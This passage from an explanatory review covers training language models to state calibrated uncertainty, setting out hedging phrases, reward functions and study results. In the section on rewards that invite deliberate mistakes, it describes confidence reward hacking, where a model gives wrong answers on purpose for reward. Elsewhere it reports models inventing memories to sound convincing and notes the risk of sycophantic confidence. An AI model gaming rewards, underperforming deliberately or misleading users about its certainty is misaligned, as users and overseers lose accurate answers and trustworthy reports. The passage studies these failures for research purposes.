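The accuracy scoring is also lenient. A reply counts as right if the correct name appears anywhere in it, so "It is impossible that Woody Allen directed it" would count as right if he did.

### Answers that deny themselves

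Answers like that example do occur. When Eikema and colleagues asked the tuned model who directed *Two of Us*, its output was "It is unlikely that Bryan Elsley was the director of Two of Us." A person wouldn't answer this way, since the question was who did direct it. On PopQA, 54% of the tuned model's answers contained "impossible" or "almost impossible".

Phrases like "It is unlikely that p" match the model's confidence, so they score well on cMFG, but they claim that p is probably false. A probability phrase turns an answer into a denial once the probability is low enough. As Urmson argued, "I think p" still claims that p is true, but with less commitment, so it remains an answer however unsure the speaker is.

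A probability phrase compares an answer with all the alternatives combined, while "I think" can present it as the best single candidate. Suppose a model is 25% confident that the director was Elsley and no more than 10% confident in anyone else. The director probably wasn't Elsley, but Elsley is still the model's best guess. Someone who asks for a name wants that guess, along with a warning about how weak it is.

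"I think" is a poor guide to the exact level of confidence, though. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) remark in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* that "I believe the answer is apple" could reasonably mean 30% or 70% confidence. A longer hedge can give an answer and warn that it may be wrong, as in "My best guess is Bryan Elsley, but I'm not at all sure". People do heed such warnings, as the trivia game about capital cities showed.

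The usual scoring method may discourage this solution. Yona and colleagues' instructions for judging decisiveness, which Tao and colleagues reprint, give a score of 0.6 to an example that begins "I'm not really sure about this, but I think". If the model's confidence is 0.25, that wording gets a faithfulness score of 0.65, while "It is unlikely that…" gets close to 1. A developer who chose phrases to maximise the faithfulness score would therefore choose "It is unlikely that…", even though it is unnatural.

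A better table would replace the low-confidence phrases with ones that still offer the answer, or with "I don't know". Eikema and colleagues tried a second set of phrases, from "highly improbable" to "definite", and the score rose slightly, to 0.80. But "It is highly improbable that Bryan Elsley was the director" has the same fault.

### Hedges written by stronger models

Tao and colleagues avoided these denials by having stronger models write the training sentences. They drew ten answers to each of 200 questions from Qwen3-8B, measured how closely the answers agreed in meaning, and sorted the questions into five confidence levels. GPT-5, Grok 3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote sentences for each level, and the researchers picked 40 per question, for a total of 8,000 training examples.

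These sentences read like ordinary speech. In the paper's printed sample, "I believe" appears under moderate confidence, "I think" under low confidence, and "maybe" one level below that. The lowest level consists of refusals such as "I don't have that information".

The table shows the results on SimpleQA, the set of difficult factual questions that the 200 came from, and on NQ-Open, which the training didn't use. The researchers used a small network trained on human ratings to convert each answer's wording into a number.

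| Version of Qwen3-8B | SimpleQA calibration error | SimpleQA AUROC | NQ-Open calibration error | NQ-Open AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary prompt | 0.78 | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| Request to hedge | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.57 |
| Fine-tuned, ordinary prompt | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.28 | 0.73 |

Fine-tuning beat the ordinary prompt on every measure. It also clearly beat asking the model to hedge on NQ-Open, but asking worked better on SimpleQA. With a calibration error of 0.76, the fine-tuned model was still very overconfident on hard questions. The AUROC counts a refusal as zero confidence, so some of the gain on NQ-Open may come from refusals rather than hedges.

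Another flaw in the training examples is that the stronger models wrote every sentence around the correct answer, even when all ten of Qwen's own answers were wrong. The confidence level therefore describes Qwen's answers, not necessarily the answer in the sentence. Such examples could teach a model to state things it doesn't know. Faithful Uncertainty Tuning avoids this risk because it only adds hedges to the model's own answers.

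### Rewriting the answer afterwards

*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, from May 2026, rewrites a model's finished answers without changing its weights. Instead of a single value, it gives each hedging phrase a Beta distribution, a curve over the values from 0 to 1 with two parameters, α and β. The average confidence that readers take from the phrase is α ÷ (α + β), and a larger α + β means they agree more closely. For example, phrases with Beta(12, 8) and Beta(1.2, 0.8) both average 0.6, but readers mostly place the first near 0.6 and disagree widely about the second.

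To build a dictionary of phrases, the researchers had a language model put each one into 20 sentences. Three other models each rated every sentence three times for how confident it sounded. These models took the place of human readers, and their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.85 with human ratings on a separate test.

Rewriting an answer takes four steps:

1. Estimate the model's confidence, for example from the agreement among 20 answers.
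2. Correct the estimate with a formula fitted to questions whose right answers are known.
3. Find the five phrases in the dictionary whose distributions are closest to the corrected one.
4. Have a language model rewrite the answer with those phrases as a guide.

The correction in the second step is

corrected average = σ(*w* × log(average ÷ (1 − average)) + *b*),

where σ is the function that converts reward scores into probabilities, and *w* and *b* are fitted numbers. If a model's answers agree 90% of the time but such answers are right only 60% of the time, the formula can bring the 0.9 down towards 0.6. The result is closer to factual than to faithful calibration. The paper does use the word "faithfulness", but for how little the truth would surprise a reader who had believed the wording. By that measure, a wrong answer is worse if readers agree that it sounds confident.

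Across five models and three question sets, the method reduced this surprise by up to 66% and calibration error by up to 58%. The improvement in telling right answers from wrong ones was smaller. These are the AUROCs when the confidence estimate came from agreement among answers:

| Question set | Original wording | Request to hedge | Rewritten |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
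| SQuAD 2.0 (reading comprehension) | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.66 |

Much of the calibration gain must therefore come from making overconfident answers sound less confident overall.

The distributions may also contribute less than the design suggests. When confidence comes from 20 sampled answers, α is the number in the largest group of matching answers and β is the number outside it, so α + β is 20 for practically every question. The spread of the target then reflects the number of samples, not how much readers disagree. But the dictionary clearly helps. When the researchers gave the rewriting model the target distribution without any phrases, its wording followed the target less closely.

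Because the dictionary contains phrases such as "my random guess is", this method can express very low confidence in an answer without denying it. Its main drawback is that every question requires 20 samples and a rewrite, while a fine-tuned model answers once.

### A failed experiment and a partial rescue

Fine-tuning works only if the examples include enough doubt. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) tried to teach Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, to state its confidence as a percentage after each answer. He preregistered his plan and success criteria. The untuned model gave near-maximum confidence to 97.7% of its answers, and its AUROC was 0.55, where 0.5 is chance.

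Cacioli asked the model each of 2,000 trivia questions ten times and counted how many answers were right. He set the confidence label at 95% if all ten were right and 5% if all ten were wrong. He kept only the 1,107 questions where the model's most common answer was correct, to avoid training it on false answers.

The experiment failed. AUROC fell to 0.51 and accuracy from 57.2% to 49.6%. The filter had removed nearly all the low-confidence examples, so the model could fit the training data well by answering "95%" to everything.

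Cacioli then removed the filter and trained on all 2,000 questions, and AUROC rose to 0.77, above the 0.70 he got from token probabilities. As a control, he trained another copy with the confidence labels shuffled among the questions, and its AUROC was 0.50. The first model had therefore learned something from the labels beyond the format of the answers.

The rescue was only partial. Accuracy still fell by 7.5 points, and the improvement comes from an unplanned analysis of one training run on one small model. The model also used almost nothing but the two extreme percentages:

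| Stated confidence | Answers | Share that were right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 498 | 77.1% |
| 5% | 494 | 22.3% |

This reflects the training data, in which the ten answers were all right or all wrong for 85% of the questions. Cacioli's labels are based on the number of right answers, which requires an answer key, though he calls them a measure of self-consistency. A model that gave the same wrong answer ten times would get a label of 5% under his method and "certain" under Faithful Uncertainty Tuning.

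Two confidence levels are enough to choose between "I think" and "I know". But if this model used "I know" whenever it now gives 95% confidence, almost a quarter of those answers would be wrong.

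## Teaching calibrated wording with rewards

Fine-tuning on examples gives a model hedges to imitate. With reinforcement learning, nobody has to choose a hedge for each answer in advance, but the reward has to be higher for honest confidence than for bluffing or excessive caution. The adjusted reward that Leng and colleagues tried doesn't meet this requirement, because it is highest when the model states either 100% or 0% confidence.

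### Why the Brier reward favours honesty

Suppose a model's answer has a probability *p* of being right, and the model states a confidence of *q*. The Brier reward is the Brier score with a minus sign in front, so it is −(1 − *q*)² for a right answer and −*q*² for a wrong one. On average, the model earns

−*p*(1 − *q*)² − (1 − *p*)*q*² = −(*q* − *p*)² − *p*(1 − *p*).

The last term doesn't depend on *q*, and the term before it is never above zero. The model therefore gets the highest average reward when *q* = *p*, that is, when it states its true chance of being right. If that chance is 70%, stating 70% gives an average reward of −0.21, stating 50% gives −0.25 and stating 100% gives −0.30.

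Squaring the distance between the stated confidence and the outcome is essential. If the penalty were the distance itself, a model that is right 70% of the time would average −0.42 by stating 70% and −0.30 by stating 100%, so it would score better by overstating its confidence. Statisticians call a rule that rewards honest probabilities a proper scoring rule. To apply one, the developer needs to know only whether each answer was right, not the value of *p*.

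### A reward for "I think" and "I know"

The same idea works with words. In this invented scheme, the developer rewards each answer according to its opening:

| Opening | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "I know" | +1 | −4 | 5*p* − 4 |
| "I think" | +0.5 | −0.5 | *p* − 0.5 |
| No answer | 0 | 0 | 0 |

"I think" has a higher expected reward than silence when *p* is above 0.5. "I know" has a higher expected reward than "I think" when 5*p* − 4 > *p* − 0.5, which simplifies to *p* > 0.875.

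| Chance of being right | "I know" | "I think" | Best choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40% | −2.00 | −0.10 | No answer |
| 70% | −0.50 | +0.20 | "I think" |
| 85% | +0.25 | +0.35 | "I think" |
| 95% | +0.75 | +0.45 | "I know" |

The 4-point penalty for a wrong "I know" gives the model a reason to say "I think". If the penalty were only 1 point, "I know" would earn 2*p* − 1 on average, exactly twice as much as "I think". The model would then say "I know" whenever it was more likely right than wrong, and would never say "I think".

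The scheme adds together two of Kalai and colleagues' threshold tests, with the points in each halved. An answer with "I think" counts only in the test with a threshold of 0.5, where a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains. An answer with "I know" also counts in a test with a threshold of 0.875, where a wrong answer loses seven times as many points as a right one gains. Unlike a single threshold, the combination gives the model a reason to distinguish between answers it is willing to give.

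A developer would also have to decide how to reward a plain statement, one without "I think" or "I know". Readers take such a statement as confident, so it should get the same reward when right and the same penalty when wrong as one with "I know". If the penalty were smaller, the model could sound just as confident at less risk by leaving out "I know".

### Rewards that invite deliberate mistakes

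The Brier reward has a serious flaw when developers use it alone. A model that honestly reports its probability *p* of being correct earns −*p*(1 − *p*) on average, which is highest when *p* is 0 or 1. A model that isn't sure of the capital of Mauritania could therefore earn the maximum reward by answering "Paris" with 0% confidence.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, prevent this by adding a point for a right answer. Their method is called reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, or RLCR, and its reward is

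1 − (1 − *q*)² for a right answer, and −*q*² for a wrong one.

If the model states its confidence honestly, its average reward is *p* − *p*(1 − *p*), or *p*². This rises with *p*, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its true chance of being right. An honest model with a 70% chance of being right now earns 0.49 on average, while answering "Paris" with 0% confidence still earns 0.

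If the developer doubles the Brier term without doubling the bonus, the average reward becomes 2*p*² − *p*, which is negative whenever *p* is below 0.5. The model would then gain by deliberately giving a wrong answer to any question it would probably get wrong.

Some proper scoring rules can't be repaired this way. The logarithmic rule gives a score of log *q* for a right answer and log(1 − *q*) for a wrong one, so its scores have no lower limit. With a one-point bonus for right answers, a model would still score higher by making a deliberate mistake whenever its best answer had less than about a 65% chance of being right. A larger bonus lowers this threshold but can't eliminate it. Damani and colleagues prove that a large enough bonus always works if the difference between a rule's penalties for right and wrong answers has an upper limit, as it does for the Brier score.

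Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) show in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* that this danger, which they call confidence reward hacking, can arise in training on practical datasets when the reward allows it. They also prove that any reward that rules it out is equivalent to a mixture of threshold tests like Kalai and colleagues', plus in some cases a fixed bonus for being right. In RLCR, a threshold of *t* gets a weight of 2(1 − *t*), so the low thresholds count most. The invented scheme for "I think" and "I know" is also safe, because no option in it gives a higher reward for a wrong answer than for a right one.

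### What RLCR achieved

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require the model to combine facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of these paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. For each question, the model wrote out its reasoning, gave an answer, discussed what might be wrong with it, and stated its confidence as a number between 0 and 1.

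For comparison, the researchers trained another copy of the model with a reward for correctness only. They also trained a separate classifier, a second full-sized network, to predict whether that copy's answers were right. The test questions from HotpotQA came with all the necessary paragraphs. The other six test sets covered trivia, science, maths and common sense.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | HotpotQA AUROC | Accuracy on other sets | Calibration error on other sets | AUROC on other sets |
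| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness only, with classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The model trained for correctness has a calibration error equal to its error rate in both cases (37% and 46%), so it must have stated close to 100% confidence almost every time. RLCR nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA while lowering accuracy by less than a percentage point. The rise in AUROC is at least as important, because it means the model's confidence also became a better guide to which answers were right. Several of the methods in earlier sections mostly made a model less confident on all answers.

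The comparison slightly favours RLCR, because the model trained for correctness was never trained to state its confidence. That model's token probabilities were more informative than its stated confidence. On HotpotQA, they separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.72, a little better than RLCR's 0.69, but they were as overconfident as its stated confidence.

When the researchers trained on maths problems instead, RLCR reduced the calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10 with almost no change in accuracy. The separate classifier matched that error and was better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.78 against 0.67). Fine-tuning briefly on 500 written analyses of uncertainty before RLCR raised its AUROC to 0.78, but accuracy on other subjects fell from 50.9% to 43.8%.

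Having the model discuss its doubts helped less than the reward did. Without the discussion, the RLCR model's calibration error on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09, and its answers were less than half as long. Adding a discussion to the model trained only for correctness reduced its error from 0.37 to 0.34.

An error of 0.21 on unfamiliar questions is still large. Damani and colleagues also checked whether the model's confidence levels were consistent with each other. If it gives several incompatible answers to a question on different tries, its confidence levels for them should add up to no more than 100%. The totals were close to 100% on HotpotQA but often exceeded it on other question sets.

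### Punishing overconfidence more than caution

Two rewards can both favor honesty but penalize overconfidence and underconfidence differently. The Brier reward penalizes overstating confidence by 20 percentage points exactly as much as understating it by 20. Tan and colleagues also tested a reward that gives *q*, the model's stated confidence, for a right answer and *q* + log(1 − *q*) for a wrong one. If the true chance of being right is 70%, stating 90% lowers the expected reward by 0.13 compared with stating 70%, while stating 50% lowers it by only 0.05.

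In theory, a model at the optimum is equally honest under both rules. Real training stops short of the optimum, and Tan and colleagues found that models tended to err in the direction their reward punished less. A developer can therefore choose which kind of error to risk by choosing the rule. In Zhou and colleagues' trivia game, players recovered completely from needless hedges but not from confident errors, which is a reason to prefer a rule that punishes overconfidence more than needless hedging.

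### Scoring the reader's forecast

RLCR trains a model to state its confidence as a number after a short answer. A paragraph about a disease or a historical figure contains many claims, so one number can't express the model's confidence in each of them. In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) instead base the reward on a reader's predictions. The reader sees the model's paragraph, then assigns probabilities to the possible answers to a related question. The model's reward is the logarithm of the probability that the reader gave to the right answer.

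In one of their examples, the question is what Hiram Percy Maxim invented for guns, and the right answer is a silencer. The trained model wrote that there was a 50% chance it was the Maxim gun, 25% the silencer and 25% the machine gun, although these options overlap because the Maxim gun is a machine gun. If a reader adopted those probabilities, the model's reward would be log 0.25, or about −1.4. If the paragraph convinced the reader that it was definitely the silencer, the reward would be 0, the maximum. If it named only the Maxim gun, the reader would give the silencer almost no probability, and the reward would be far lower.

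This use of the logarithmic rule doesn't encourage deliberate mistakes, because the model earns points only for the probability given to the correct answer. An absurd answer with 0% confidence therefore earns nothing. In RLCR's setting, by contrast, a model can earn reward for a wrong answer by correctly predicting that it is wrong.

Band and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B in two stages:

1. They sampled several paragraphs on each topic from the model and had a stronger model summarise them, with confidence statements based on how often each claim appeared. They then fine-tuned Llama on the summaries.
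2. They used reinforcement learning with the reader's reward. Since people can't read every paragraph in training, two networks stood in for the reader. One listed the possible answers in the paragraph, and the other gave each a probability.

In the final test, human readers made the forecasts and were told to ignore what they already knew. The questions came from TriviaQA, the trivia dataset used in training.

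| Training | Accuracy of readers' top answers | Calibration error of readers' forecasts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reward for factual accuracy only | 59.6% | 0.404 |
| Fine-tuning on summaries | 57.4% | 0.163 |
| Fine-tuning, then the reader's reward | 60.1% | 0.116 |

The model trained for accuracy made no confidence statements. Readers' calibration error equaled the model's error rate, so they evidently believed nearly everything it wrote. Most of the improvement came from the fine-tuning stage. Training with the reward then reduced the remaining error by more than a quarter and recovered the lost accuracy.

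The benefit carried over to other kinds of text, although these tests used language models as the readers. On biomedical questions, the calibration error was 0.34, compared with 0.62 for the model trained for accuracy. On biographies, which were not used in either stage of training, it was 0.27 compared with 0.60. The biographies also contained a larger share of true claims, but Band and colleagues attribute this to the model making vaguer claims.

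The model used some of its strengtheners on claims that are too vague to be wrong and tell the reader little. One sample paragraph lists several uncertain details about a drug lord's life and then calls it "certain" that she left a lasting legacy of violence. Another expresses certainty that a space probe's mission was an important achievement. The hedges on specific facts are more useful, but many are percentages, and a paragraph with a percentage in every other sentence is tiring to read. Band and colleagues note that percentages are also unambiguous, so their results don't show how well people would interpret vaguer hedges such as "I think".

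### Rewarding what a listener accepts

*LACIE* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) simplifies the reader's task to accepting or rejecting an answer. This makes the reward sensitive to anything that sounds confident, including an authoritative tone or a lot of detail. Before training, for example, models sometimes invented memories to support an answer, such as having seen a film in the cinema.

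The researchers had Mistral 7B write ten answers to each of 10,000 trivia questions. They removed the answer itself from each reply, so that another copy of Mistral, playing the listener, had to judge by the wording. The listener gave a probability of accepting each reply, and the researchers counted anything above the median of 0.66 as acceptance. They then ranked the outcomes:

1. a right answer that the listener accepts, or a wrong answer that the listener rejects
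2. a right answer that the listener rejects
3. a wrong answer that the listener accepts.

Comparing replies to the same question produced about 14,000 pairs, each with a better and a worse reply. The researchers trained the model on these pairs with direct preference optimisation, so LACIE uses rankings instead of numerical rewards. Misplaced trust ranks as worse than misplaced doubt. This implies that the model should sound convincing only when it is more likely right than wrong, but the ranking doesn't determine how much more likely.

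Training with the simulated listener raised the AUROC from 0.54 to 0.74 for Mistral 7B and from 0.53 to 0.80 for Llama 3 70B. Training the same models to prefer right answers, without a listener, raised it to only 0.58 and 0.65.

Five people then judged the answers Mistral gave to 100 questions before and after training, as if they came from a teammate in a trivia game. The researchers excluded any question whose answer that judge already knew.

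| Outcome | Before training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right answer accepted | 31 | 30 |
| Right answer rejected | 6 | 7 |
| Wrong answer accepted | 32 | 17 |
| Wrong answer rejected | 10 | 24 |

People accepted 47% fewer wrong answers from the trained model, and almost as many right ones. Under the scoring in Zhou and colleagues' trivia game (+1 for relying on a right answer, −1 for a wrong one), their total would have risen from −1 to +13. This is the most direct evidence so far that training a real model's wording can help people decide what to believe. The study was small, though, and different people judged each version of the model, so some of the difference may be due to differences between the two groups.

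Hedging may not account for all of the improvement either. The trained model declined to answer 25% of the questions in the automated test, up from less than 1%, although no training example showed it declining. Its hedges sounded natural. When asked which Michelle Pfeiffer film a song helped promote, it replied, "I think it was a Batman movie. But I'm not too sure." The doubt was justified, because the film was *Dangerous Minds*.

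Its confident answers could be less pleasant. After naming the month of the attack on Pearl Harbor, it gave its confidence as 100% and its reason as "Pearl Harbor. Duh." Stengel-Eskin and colleagues acknowledge that a model that keeps pointing out how easy the questions are may annoy its users. The ranking doesn't reward politeness, so a developer who wants it would have to add it separately.

### Rewarding a match with internal confidence

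The methods described so far all check answers against the truth. Liu and colleagues instead aim mainly for faithful calibration, using a method called reinforcement learning with metacognitive feedback. The model writes a confidence number after each sentence of its reply and gets a higher reward when the number is close to its internal confidence in that sentence.

For each question, the model writes 32 replies, and the researchers estimate its internal confidence from how consistent its sampled answers are. The total reward also includes the smaller goals of accuracy, factual calibration and correct formatting. Training then favours replies that score above the average for their question.

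The metacognitive part is an extra step in which the model judges its own success. After each reply, the researchers ask it how well its stated confidence matches its internal confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1. They compare this with the share of sentences whose stated confidence really was within 0.10 of the internal value:

*Z* = 1 − (predicted share − actual share)².

Training multiplies the faithfulness part of a reply's advantage by 1 + *Z*, but only if the reply is more faithful than average for its question. Among these replies, training therefore gives the most weight to those the model judged accurately.

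Suppose a reply has four sentences and three are within 0.10, so the actual share is 0.75. If the model predicts 0.80, *Z* is almost exactly 1 and the multiplier is 2. If it guesses poorly and predicts 0.25, *Z* is 0.75 and the multiplier is still 1.75. The multiplier therefore mostly gives faithful replies more weight in general, with a modest adjustment for accurate self-judgement.

The researchers also used self-judgement to choose the training questions. They asked each model to rate how well its wording matched its confidence on PopQA questions, then trained it on the 1,000 questions with the highest ratings and the 1,000 with the lowest. Qwen3 8B was more accurate (57% against 23%) and more faithful when trained on these questions than when trained on randomly chosen ones.

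### From numbers to hedges

The trained model expresses its confidence only as numbers. To turn these into hedges, Liu and colleagues have another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, rewrite the reply using a list of suitable phrases for each confidence level and a description of the intended audience. Because the stages are separate, a developer can change the style of the hedges without repeating the expensive training, but the trained model never learns to hedge by itself.

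The results use cMFG*, the revised faithfulness score that ignores confidence levels a model never uses. A model that hedges every answer equally can still score well. For example, if its internal confidence were spread evenly between 60% and 100%, a model that stated 80% every time would be off by only 10 percentage points on average.

The table shows averages over ten sets of questions.

| Training or prompt | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
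| --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| MetaFaith prompt | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Faithful Uncertainty Tuning | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Plain reinforcement learning, numbers | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| With metacognitive feedback, numbers | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| With metacognitive feedback, rewritten as hedges | 0.82 | 0.83 |

With a prompt like MetaFaith's, GPT-5 scored 0.61 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.70. Their answers expressed uncertainty in words, so it is fairest to compare them with the rewritten hedges, which still scored well above both. But the larger models were much more accurate. GPT-5 got 69% of the questions right and Gemini 78%, compared with 41% for the trained Llama and 57% for the trained Qwen.

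On PopQA, the numbers followed the model's internal confidence about equally well at every level, including the low levels where Faithful Uncertainty Tuning did poorly, so the high scores don't come from uniform hedging. The scores for the rewritten hedges deserve more caution, because Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite both wrote the hedges and judged how confident they sounded. Human annotators preferred the rewritten replies to those from Faithful Uncertainty Tuning at least 95% of the time, but they rated qualities such as naturalness and helpfulness, not whether each hedge matched the model's confidence.

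The biggest advantage of metacognitive feedback over plain reinforcement learning is that the skill transfers better. Plain training brought Qwen to 0.75 on PopQA, the only set it trained on, but left it at 0.20 on a test of spotting false claims. With metacognitive feedback, Qwen scored at least 0.82 on every set. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the model's better awareness of its own performance. The multiplier's general boost to faithful replies could also explain some of the improvement, and a comparison with training that has no multiplier can't separate the two explanations.

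Metacognitive feedback wasn't better on every measure. Liu and colleagues also report a Brier score, which in their study compares the model's internal confidence, not its stated confidence, with correctness. Lower scores are better. Llama scored 0.20 after plain reinforcement learning and 0.26 with metacognitive feedback, while Qwen scored 0.26 and 0.19. So with metacognitive feedback, Llama's stated confidence matched its internal confidence more closely, but its internal confidence predicted correctness less accurately.

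### What each reward aims at

The model with the faulty almanac is an example of how the aims differ. It always gives the same answer to a given question, but only 60% of its answers are right. Suppose it can't tell which ones are right.

| Method | What the reward depends on | What the almanac model should convey |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RLCR | Whether the answer is right, and how close the stated number is to that outcome | 60% confidence |
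| Band and colleagues' reward | The probability a reader gives to the right answer | Whatever wording leads readers to 60% |
| LACIE | Whether a listener accepts right answers and rejects wrong ones | Conviction or doubt, depending on how costly misplaced trust is |
| Faithfulness reward | How close the stated number is to internal confidence | 100% confidence |

The last row covers only the faithfulness reward. Liu and colleagues' full reward also includes accuracy and factual calibration, so it would move the model away from 100%.

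Where developers have reliable answer keys, rewards based on the truth are the better choice for a user who wants to know which answers to check. They also address the weakness Kumaran found in models' confidence ratings, which reflected how likely a model was to stick with an answer more than whether the answer was correct. But many questions have no answer key. Developers can still use a faithfulness reward for those, because it needs only the model's own repeated answers, though it can't correct errors the model has learned with confidence.

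An accurate probability can still mislead once another model puts it into words, because readers interpret words like "likely" differently. The listener-based rewards avoid this problem by training on the reader's response, provided that the simulated reader responds as real readers do. For example, developers could simulate a reader who discounts routine hedges, as people do in Japanese, so that the model would have to learn stronger hedges.

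## When a model should hedge, assert or give a number

Even if a model's internal confidence is a good guide to whether it is right, the model still has to choose which doubts to mention. A 300-word reply might contain twenty claims, few of them completely certain, and people disagree about how many need a hedge.

### Hedging every uncertain claim

The simplest policy is to hedge each claim in proportion to how uncertain the model is, as the faithful generation score rewards. The main argument for this policy is that users rarely say what they need an answer for. Someone who asks for the capital of Mauritania may be doing a crossword or booking a flight, and a hedged answer lets them decide whether the uncertainty matters. People also paste answers into emails and reports, where a hedge can alert readers who never saw the question.

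But almost any claim could be wrong, so this policy can easily turn into hedging everything. A hedge is informative only because other sentences don't have one. Suppose a model makes 100 claims, of which 80 are right:

| Claims the model hedges | Share of hedged claims that are wrong | Share of plain claims that are wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 15 wrong and 5 right | 75% | 6% |
| All 20 wrong and 60 right | 25% | 0% |
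| All 100 | 20% | No plain claims |

In the second row, the hedges are only a weak warning, and readers get most of the information from the plain statements. That might suit a pharmacist who wants a few claims that are safe to use without checking. Most readers would probably learn to ignore the hedges, as people seem to do with routine hedges in Japanese. In the last row, readers learn nothing from a hedge beyond the model's overall error rate.

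Austin's standard avoids some of this because it calls for a hedge only when there is a concrete reason to suspect a mistake in the case at hand.

Needless caveats also annoy people. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* for March 2026 describe an update to GPT-5.3 Instant that reduced "unnecessary dead ends, caveats, and overly declarative phrasing" in response to user feedback. Users had evidently complained about both too much caution and too much assertion in the same model. But feedback is a risky guide, since a user annoyed by a caveat may not know whether it was needed.

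### Hedging only where it would change a decision

Another policy is to mention a doubt only if the listener would act differently because of it. If an answer has a probability *p* of being right, a mistake would cost the user *L*, and checking would cost *c*, then checking is worthwhile when

(1 − *p*) × *L* > *c*.

Suppose a model is 90% sure which city an embassy is in. If a wrong booking would cost the user £300 and looking up the address would take £2 worth of their time, the expected loss from not checking is £30, so the model should mention its doubt. If the user is doing a crossword and a mistake would cost them the equivalent of 50p, the expected loss is 5p, so the model can answer without hedging.

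This keeps hedges rare enough for people to notice. However, the same arithmetic would allow a plain answer to the crossword clue at 60% confidence, where the expected loss is still only 20p. A user who later learned that the model was close to guessing could fairly complain, since a plain statement normally implies that the speaker knows the answer. The model also has to estimate the stakes, and the user may not have mentioned the flight.

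A sensible compromise is to hedge below some fixed level of confidence whatever the stakes, and to let high stakes justify hedges above it.

### Numbers instead of words

Percentages avoid the vagueness of hedges. Ulmer and colleagues cite studies in which people took "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%. In other studies they cite, people tended to prefer expressing their own uncertainty in words but receiving other people's in numbers.

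The probability people attach to a word also depends on the subject. People take "possible" to mean a higher probability when it describes a risk of deafness than when it describes an equally common risk of insomnia. One explanation is that speakers soften bad news and listeners allow for this. If so, people would overestimate the risks described by a model that doesn't soften bad news, which is a reason to prefer numbers in medicine.

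Numbers can also mislead. Listeners treat multiples of five as approximate and other numbers as precise, so "I'm 73% sure" suggests that the model has measured something. People who are less comfortable with numbers may misread them. In a 2016 study by Løhre and Teigen, people found "It is 60% certain" more trustworthy and "I am 60% certain" more agreeable and engaging. A model that is only reporting its own confidence should still say "I am 60% certain", because "It is 60% certain" sounds like a fact about the world.

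Researchers have mostly used numerical confidence. Of the 40 papers that Ulmer and colleagues surveyed, 61% used it and 16% worked hedges naturally into the answer. Numbers are easier to extract and score, but they aren't necessarily better for users.

A percentage is most useful to someone weighing odds, such as a person deciding whether to insure a parcel. It should be a round number, and the developer should have tested the model's percentages on that kind of question, because they are often badly calibrated without training.

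### Adapting to the listener

Ulmer and colleagues argue that models should express doubt more as people do, which they call anthropomimetic uncertainty. They reason that users will treat chatbots somewhat like people anyway, so a chatbot's hedges should work the way users expect. They aren't asking for models that seem more human.

They propose that a model use similar expressions for similar probabilities, because individual people mostly do. They also propose that it adapt its wording to each user, since people differ in how much risk they tolerate and what they already know. These aims are in tension, but they are compatible if the model is consistent with each user. For example, it could use "probably" the same way throughout one person's conversations, and give a blunter warning to another person who has ignored its hedges before.

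Current models also change how they express confidence for worse reasons, such as the role they are assigned. Ulmer and colleagues gave six commercial models the same 250 trivia questions in different roles, such as an employee answering a boss or a suspect under interrogation. In a neutral setting, most models either didn't express confidence or did so only in words or only in numbers. As a citizen addressing a monarch, they almost always expressed uncertainty, often in both words and numbers. Calibration also varied drastically between roles. Since the questions were the same, much of this hedging looks like deference the models learned from human text.

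A model can adapt how it expresses confidence to the listener, but it should convey the same level of confidence to everyone. Otherwise personalisation becomes a form of sycophancy, in which users who dislike doubt hear less of it.

### Keeping "I think" for doubt

A model that copies people also copies their other uses of "I think". In conversation, the phrase can mark an opinion or soften a correction, and listeners can usually tell which from the situation. Someone reading a chatbot's reply has less context. If the model writes "I think al dente is better" and "I think you've got the wrong city" when it has no doubts, its "I think it's Nouakchott" becomes a weaker warning that the answer may be wrong.

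A model can give an opinion or correct a user politely without saying "I think". For example, it can say "I'd go for al dente" or "The capital is Nouakchott, but it's easy to confuse with Nouadhibou." As a rough rule, if someone could look the answer up, "I think" should mean that the model has some doubt.

### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. As a rough rule, the October 2025 version asks models to mention a doubt if it "would (or should) influence the user's behavior" (OpenAI, 2025). The words "or should" cover a user who ought to check but probably won't. Models should give more explicit warnings when the doubt is greater or the stakes are higher.

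Under that version, models should also express uncertainty in words and avoid percentages unless a user or developer asks for them. They should use "I don't know" when they have no leading guess, and "I think", "I believe" or "It might be" when they have one with a decent chance of being wrong. They should use phrases such as "If my information is up to date" when the source of the doubt may matter.

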